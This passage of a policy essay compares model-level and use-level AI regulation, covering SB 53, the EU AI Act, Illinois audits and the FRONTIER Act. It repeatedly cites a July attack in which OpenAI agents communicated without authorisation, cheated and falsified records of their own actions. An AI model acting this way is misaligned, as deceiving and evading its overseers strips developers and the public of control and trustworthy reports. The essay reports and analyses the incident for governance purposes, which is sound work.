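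However, the containment answer lends considerable support to the case for model-level rules. The operator was also the developer, and the duty would have to apply before anyone had chosen a final use for the model. The duty would also need a trigger, since a law could not reasonably require an isolated laboratory for every program that sorts email, and the natural trigger is the model's capabilities. The common law treats dangerous animals similarly, placing the duty on the keeper but making its strictness depend on the nature of the animal. The keeper of a tiger is liable for an attack even if he took great care, while a dog's owner is liable without fault only if he knew that the dog was dangerous.

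Containment also leaves the model unchanged. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the model did not pursue the aims its developer intended) as of security. Unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and training reinforced some of the related cheating. A customer who ran such a model could isolate it but probably would not know about the tendency. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether this kind of misbehaviour began in particular training runs, which would require the developer's records.

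*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) warned about proposals that overlook this stage, arguing that many ignore the technical realities of creating powerful AI safely. A law that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered the July attack.

### What AI laws have in common with older ones

Four laws now place duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act began to apply its provisions for these models in August 2025. According to Tam's *United States*, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements.

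All four use training compute as a trigger, much as REACH uses tonnage. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 uses 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did, and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

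Like REACH, the EU's rules also require suppliers to pass information down the supply chain. A developer must tell companies that build on its model what the model can do and what its limits are, much as a solvent maker supplies a safety data sheet. Most developers of free open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model poses a systemic risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that general-purpose AI needed separate treatment in the act because it is more like a service than a product.

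The state laws rely mainly on safety plans that developers write for themselves. A large developer in California must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. SB 1047 would have added a duty of reasonable care. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that later state bills shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and that their disclosures will give legislators evidence for later laws.

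Drug makers have to report side effects, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to report attacks. AI developers now have similar duties, but the July attack on Hugging Face shows that these duties depend heavily on how an incident is defined. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the July attack caused neither.

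Another clause in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify parts of some records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw this only on a small scale, so it is doubtful that California could have required a report if OpenAI had kept quiet. Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and this case seems to illustrate that need.

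Illinois added yearly audits by an independent body, which advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws. These audits resemble the factory inspections that follow UL certification. But UL tests a toaster against a written standard for all toasters, while an AI developer largely writes its own plan. An audit could show that the developer had followed its plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

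None of the four laws requires anyone to approve a model before release. Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53 as relying on disclosure instead of restrictions on what models can do. The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a risky model and fine the developer for refusing, but this is closer to a product recall than to drug approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making release conditional on government testing. Congress had not passed this or any similar bill by the end of November 2026.

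Some of the newer federal proposals would create emergency powers instead. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power in a draft by Anthropic. The government could halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. That judicial check was missing when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June.

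### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often has to use rough proxies, but they think training compute is an unusually hard one to define. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and it is unclear whether the computing power for that should count. Training runs also fail and restart, and future models may continue learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be covered by the law in New York but not in Illinois.

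A law could instead apply to any model with a particular dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then avoid being covered by not looking for that ability. The same incentive worried Narayanan and Kapoor, and it is a strong reason to require every developer above some simpler threshold to test its models.

One proposal would regulate a whole company once it crosses a threshold, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its proponents point out that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or hundreds of small models might together do what one could not.

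The July attack, which came a year after they wrote, fits their argument well. The number of operations used to train a model is the same whether a company runs one copy of it or 1,200. Many of the failures that let the attack happen were in OpenAI's servers and in how its staff handled warnings. Rules for the company could address all of these failures.

A spending threshold also has gaps. It would miss a company that spent $300 million on an open-weight model nearly as good as the best, and a small business that downloaded the model and ran a thousand agents without supervision. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, which would make the second gap more serious. And while a company's budget shows that it can afford precautions, a regulator would still have to know what the company's models can do to decide which precautions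 it needs.

Legislators have tended to combine thresholds based on the model with thresholds based on the company. SB 53 uses both computing operations and revenue. Anthropic's framework, on which its draft is based, tests both model size and company size, according to Baker Botts. The company must have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but bases its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

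### The remaining case for rules on use

AI-Radar, an Italian website, argues for regulating uses on practical grounds. It says licences for models and restrictions on open weights fail because people can copy a released model at almost no cost, so these rules mostly burden companies that obey the law. It proposes heavier duties for riskier uses, starting with transparency for ordinary consumer chatbots.

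The point about copying is correct for published models, but it doesn't apply to a model still on the developer's servers, such as the one behind the July attack.

Rules on use are not necessarily lighter, either. If every use of AI needs a written risk assessment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, organizations will have more paperwork, senior managers will decide which uses to allow, and other employees will experiment less. Citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that much of the economic benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from such experiments. This is a good objection to broad rules like those in the Texas bill, but it has less force against a narrow rule for, say, software that recommends cancer treatment.

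Even Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely solely on rules for users. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it, because abuse is much easier to detect across hundreds of an account's requests than in a single request. This duty would apply to OpenAI, which hosts its own models, and to a cloud company that hosts someone else's, but not to a person running a model on their own computer.

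Congress may use the distinction between models and uses to divide power between the federal government and the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House draft that would, for three years, block state laws on how developers build models but leave in place state laws on how people use them. A state could still regulate a hospital's use of a model, but generally not how the developer trained it.

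The FRONTIER Act would separately stop states from adding their own requirements for developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her revisions by 1 December, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
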